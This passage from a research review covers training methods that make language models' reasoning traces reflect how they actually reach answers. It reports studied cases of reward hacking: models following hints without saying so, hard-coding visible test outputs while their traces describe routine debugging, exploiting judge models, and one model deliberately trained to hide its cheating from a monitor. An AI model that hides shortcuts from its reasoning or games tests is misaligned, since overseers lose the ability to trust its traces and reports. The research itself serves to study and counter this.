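where $\odot$ is multiplication position by position, and $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant during learning. The two products add up to $XW$, so the layer's output is the same as before. Only the first product can change $W$, which leaves the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=\sum_{t\in C}x_t^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_t}$$

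Ordinary training adds up the same terms over every position. Suppose a layer has a single weight and three positions, one each in the prompt, trace and answer, with inputs 2, 3 and 1 and error signals 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The ordinary gradient is $1.0+0.6+0.4=2.0$, while CoT Gradient gives 0.6, the term from the trace position.

The answer still affects learning, because its error signal reaches the trace positions through the attention layers. Training therefore changes how the model computes its trace to make rewarded answers more likely. But the model uses the same weights at every position, so an update learned in the trace could also strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer. CoT Gradient therefore discourages the model from bypassing its trace but does not prevent it.

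### More disclosure, much the same shortcuts

The first experiment used arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75 per cent of the time, so a model could reach about 75 per cent accuracy by repeating it. When Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B-IT on these problems, accuracy levelled off near 75 per cent under ordinary GRPO and most of the altered versions. Under ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. All four changes made the guessed number appear in the trace much more often.

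CoT Gradient also substantially raised accuracy on the problems with wrong guesses, which is the study's best sign of better problem-solving. This gain would barely change overall accuracy because only a quarter of the problems had a wrong guess. Solving one in five of those would add 5 points.

The count of mentions can include traces that never refer to the professor, because any trace containing the guessed number qualifies. A trace that properly works out the answer therefore counts whenever the guess is right. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and compared how far each change moved the answer. As ordinary training went on, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt rather than the trace. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

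In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B-IT had to repair buggy programs, and the reward depended on tests the model could see. With every method, the pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100 per cent, but the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32 per cent. Many solutions were lookup tables that paired each visible input with its expected output. After ordinary GRPO, the traces described routine debugging and almost never showed the table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT all made the table appear in the trace far more often, but the gradient mask did not. The pattern was the same with a 12-billion-parameter model.

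Disclosure here means only that the code for the lookup table appears in the thinking section. Anyone reading the final code would see the table there too. In one printed example, the model writes in its trace that some inputs are unhandled, then presents the table as a corrected version of the program.

The third experiment is the most useful because the shortcut was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of ordinary maths problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the one trained with ordinary GRPO in accuracy without hints, and the two followed wrong hints about equally often. When they followed a hint, the GRPO model's traces revealed it less and less as training went on, while about 90 per cent of the CoT Gradient model's traces revealed it at least implicitly.

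The habit of disclosure carried over to a new situation, but the model became no better at maths and no harder to mislead. This isn't surprising, because a model can meet all three requirements by copying a hint into its trace and then into its answer. The constraint acts on the step from trace to answer, so the model can still take a shortcut in the step from prompt to trace.

### Answering without the question

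Hiding the prompt from the answer tokens doesn't block all the information they can get from it. The model computes its internal states at the trace positions while the prompt is visible, and *CASE* (2026) points out that those states still carry information from the prompt. In principle, a trace of meaningless filler could pass on the answer this way.

The strictest remedy is to give the model only the text of the trace. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to write a short trace $C$ and then predict the answer $a$ without the question. The reward is

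$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid C)-\log\pi'(a\mid C')$$

where $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $C'$ is the trace it wrote for the same question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a similar reward but left the question visible, and their models' traces on proofs shrank to almost nothing. Without the question, an empty trace would leave the model guessing.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B before training, after training with the question visible, and after training on the trace alone.

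| Task | Before | Question visible | Trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Long addition | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and by 13.2 on MMLU, but it made the answers depend more on the trace. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the traces, the constrained model lost about 9 points more accuracy than the unconstrained model, averaged over the five tasks. The constrained model's traces also helped other models predict the answers, even the much weaker GPT-2, so they were probably not written in a code that only the original model could use.

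The researchers don't claim that the reasoning trace is fully faithful. A model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. On a multiple-choice question, it could also write the answer in its trace.

### Traces that other models can continue

Another approach rewards a reasoning trace when other models can continue it from partway through and reach the same answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, in which a speaker model writes a trace and an answer. The method cuts the trace off at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length and gives each shortened version, with the question, to three listener models to finish. The speaker earns one point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up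 to nine points.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and tested it on four other reasoning benchmarks. The table shows the average results. Hint credit is the share of traces that cite the hint, among those where the hint changed the answer. The early-answer score is higher when the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly.

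| Training | Accuracy | Hint credit | Early-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Reward for crediting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |

Each reward improved its own target and damaged the other. Training on their sum left the model less accurate than before and less likely to credit hints. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weighting may also have contributed. They describe it as equal, but their formula gives three points for a correct answer and nine for full agreement among the listeners. In the combined run, the listener reward rose while the correctness reward stagnated, as one would expect if correctness had too little weight.

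The researchers solve this by training the speaker in two stages. It first learns from the listener reward alone. They then fine-tune it on correct answers, computing the loss only on the answer tokens, so this stage doesn't directly train the wording of the trace. The last row of the table shows the result.

The speaker does not seem to have cheated by announcing its answer in the first few lines, where every listener would see it. The early-answer score would have fallen if the answer had moved forward in the trace, and it didn't. The traces also became about 5 per cent shorter on three of the four benchmarks, so the improvement didn't come from writing more.

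These benchmarks are held out, so the accuracy column measures transfer. REMUL gained 1.8 points over the starting model, while training with the plain correctness reward gained 2.8. Training with the listener reward alone lost 3.2 points, and no run used only the second stage, so we can't attribute any of REMUL's gain to the listeners. The listeners made the traces reflect the use of hints more faithfully, but accuracy was slightly lower than with the correctness reward alone.

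### A limit on every prefix

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, constrain small models that learn from larger ones. In their example, a 300-foot whale has four 45-inch fish attached, and the question asks for the combined length of the fish as a percentage of the whale's. The fish measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 5 per cent. A model trained with GRPO mistakenly added the length of the fish to the whale's, got 15/315, or 4.76 per cent, and rounded it to 5.

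A common remedy is a penalty on text that the larger teacher model finds unlikely. But such a penalty works on average, so a model can make up for one terrible step with plenty of safe, predictable text. Zimmer and colleagues instead set a limit on every prefix, meaning every stretch of the response from the first token onwards. If $c_t$ is the negative log-probability that the teacher gives to token $t$, then

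$$\max_{T}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\le d$$

With $d=\log4$, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in every prefix must be at least 1/4. A response that breaks this limit gets a reward of −20, compared with +1 for a correct answer. The small model doesn't need the teacher after training.

Suppose each ordinary token adds 0.1 to the total and one bad token adds 10. If the bad token comes fifth, the average at that point is $10.4/5=2.08$, which is above the limit of 1.39, so the response fails whatever comes later. If the bad token comes fiftieth, the average is only $14.9/50=0.30$, and the response passes. The rule therefore lets ordinary tokens offset an error that comes after them, but not one that comes before. This makes it less strict than the study's title suggests, particularly towards the end of a long trace.

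The table shows final-answer accuracy and the share of all responses with both a correct final answer and reasoning that a judge model found free of errors. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Student and test | Method | Correct answer | Correct and sound | Sound share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | GRPO | 34.8% | 27.5% | 79% |
| | Constrained | 34.9% | 30.0% | 86% |
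| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | GRPO | 18.8% | 12.9% | 69% |
| | Constrained | 20.5% | 14.1% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Symbolic | GRPO | 76.2% | 64.4% | 84% |
| | Constrained | 76.1% | 65.8% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, MBPP | GRPO | 92.0% | 1.8% | 2% |
| | Constrained | 45.6% | 34.2% | 75% |

The effect is much larger in code than in maths. The code prompts contained the tests, and the GRPO model learned to copy them into its programs, which passed 92 per cent of the time but were almost never sound. In maths, the constraint raised the Llama model's accuracy but didn't make its correct answers more likely to rest on sound reasoning. Accuracy didn't change on GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers and is the closest here to a held-out maths test for a model trained on GSM8K.

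The averaging penalty also did nearly as well as the strict limit once its strength was tuned. At its best setting on MATH, 29.5 per cent of the Qwen model's responses were both correct and sound, compared with 30.0 per cent under the strict limit. On code, the figures were 34.0 and 34.2 per cent. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

The teacher's probabilities are only a rough guide to good reasoning. Across 60,000 responses, the rank correlation between the score of the worst prefix and whether the solution was correct and sound was 0.23. The limit can exclude a valid but unusual step and allow a fluent error. The judge seems more reliable, since a human annotator agreed with all 60 of the verdicts that Zimmer and colleagues had checked. They used the judge only for evaluation, so the models could not learn to suit its biases.

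### Correcting an agent's thoughts

A trace can lose its connection to the problem without getting shorter. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, saw this when they trained a vision-language model to play a card game in which the player builds a formula equal to 24 from four cards. When only the outcome was rewarded, the model began to write the same thought regardless of the cards, for example that it should add a 10 to the formula, and then acted on that thought. They call this thought collapse. It also happened with a 13-billion-parameter model and with twice as much training.

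Guided Thought Reinforcement has GPT-4o check and rewrite the model's thought at every step. For the 24-point game, GPT-4o could also run a program that finds valid formulas. The training loss adds a PPO loss for the action to an imitation loss for the corrected thought. The model trains on all past corrections as well as the newest ones, because otherwise progress stalled.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. For the household tasks, the figures for reinforcement learning are the highest reached during training.

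| Task | Before | Outcome rewards only | With corrected thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-point game | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| EZPoints (a simpler formula game) | 39.0 | 48.0 | 94.5 |
| Number line | 59.5 | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Blackjack | 25.5 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 4 | 17 |

Thought collapse was rare in the three simpler card games, so the large gain on EZPoints needs another explanation. The method also includes a format reward, a penalty for repetition and a rule that ends hopeless games early, and any of these could have helped. A comparison with a model that only imitated the corrected thoughts is cleaner, because that model also had the early-ending rule. It won 11.0 per cent of the 24-point games. The model trained with the full method did better than both the imitation model and its own corrector, GPT-4o with its program, which won 13.5 per cent.

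The correction had to continue throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced it, the gains stalled and the thoughts could collapse again. The quality of the correction also mattered, since a corrector without the program brought no improvement. Imitating GPT-4o's actions as well as its thoughts worked poorly, because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that didn't match the thought. None of these tests measured transfer from one task to another.

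### Costs in computing and accuracy

Most of the extra computation happens during training. REMUL needs nine listener continuations for every trace, and Guided Thought Reinforcement needs a call to GPT-4o at every step. Zimmer and colleagues' runs took up to 23 hours with a teacher and about 16 without. Jia and colleagues' two masks need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, a problem that CoT Gradient avoids. They therefore couldn't use the masks on DAPO-Math, where responses could reach 10,000 tokens.

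The loss in accuracy depends on whether the task needs a reasoning trace. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given point in a group conversation. One GRPO run rewarded correct decisions, and another gave a 30 per cent bonus if finishing the trace changed the decision the model would have made partway through. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.536 with reasoning before training, 0.520 after the first run and 0.549 after the run with the bonus. These differences are no larger than the variation between random seeds.

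A version fine-tuned to decide without a reasoning trace scored 0.620, but its score fell to 0.367 when it had to reason first. The developer therefore has to choose between better decisions and decisions that come with reasons. Mendi and Bent attribute the failure of reinforcement learning partly to groups in which every completion made the same wrong decision, which left GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

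### Learning to satisfy the judge

If another model scores the reasoning, training can teach a model to write what the scorer rewards. In the REMUL study, a reward for crediting hints raised hint credit by more than 12 points, but the model relied less on its trace by both of the other measures and became less accurate. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues replaced the corrected thoughts with a numerical score from a judge, the model earned more reward but won no more games.

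A model can learn to exploit its judge even when the judge is given the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run on GSM8K in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the true answer and scored each response for correctness. The scores rose sharply, but test accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty and a penalty on large gradients each limited the damage. Using judges that reason also helps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking, while those trained against reasoning judges also scored better with a separate, stronger judge. But the stronger judge is a language model too, so the same tricks might work on it.

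Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leave the judge out. They reward a trace $z_i$ for making its own output $o_i$ more likely than the other traces in the group do:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $n$ is the number of traces and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket is $\log(0.8/0.35)=0.83$. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, so filler earns nothing.

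A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code between its traces and its outputs. The researchers therefore added a second constraint that limits how far the output probabilities after a given trace can drift from the starting model's. They tested both versions on a coding model they had trained to pass visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor.

| Model | Cheating | Passes held-out tests | Cheats caught | False alarms |
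|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trace reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the second constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both parts, the model became more transparent and better at the real task, which none of Jia and colleagues' methods achieved in code repair. But the researchers had deliberately spoiled the starting model. They found that the gain came mostly from writing traces that the spoiled model could already turn into correct code, so training had recovered an ability the model still had.

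The method also repaired some of the harm from a length penalty. Anwar and colleagues shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces with a penalty like Li and colleagues', then applied their own training. On science questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost clarity and coverage, as rated by a judge model, and kept 80 per cent of the token savings.

The effect was slight on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that had not been degraded. On a set of ethical questions, the share of its traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 15 to 18 per cent, well within the margin of error, while the average trace grew from 33 sentences to 61.
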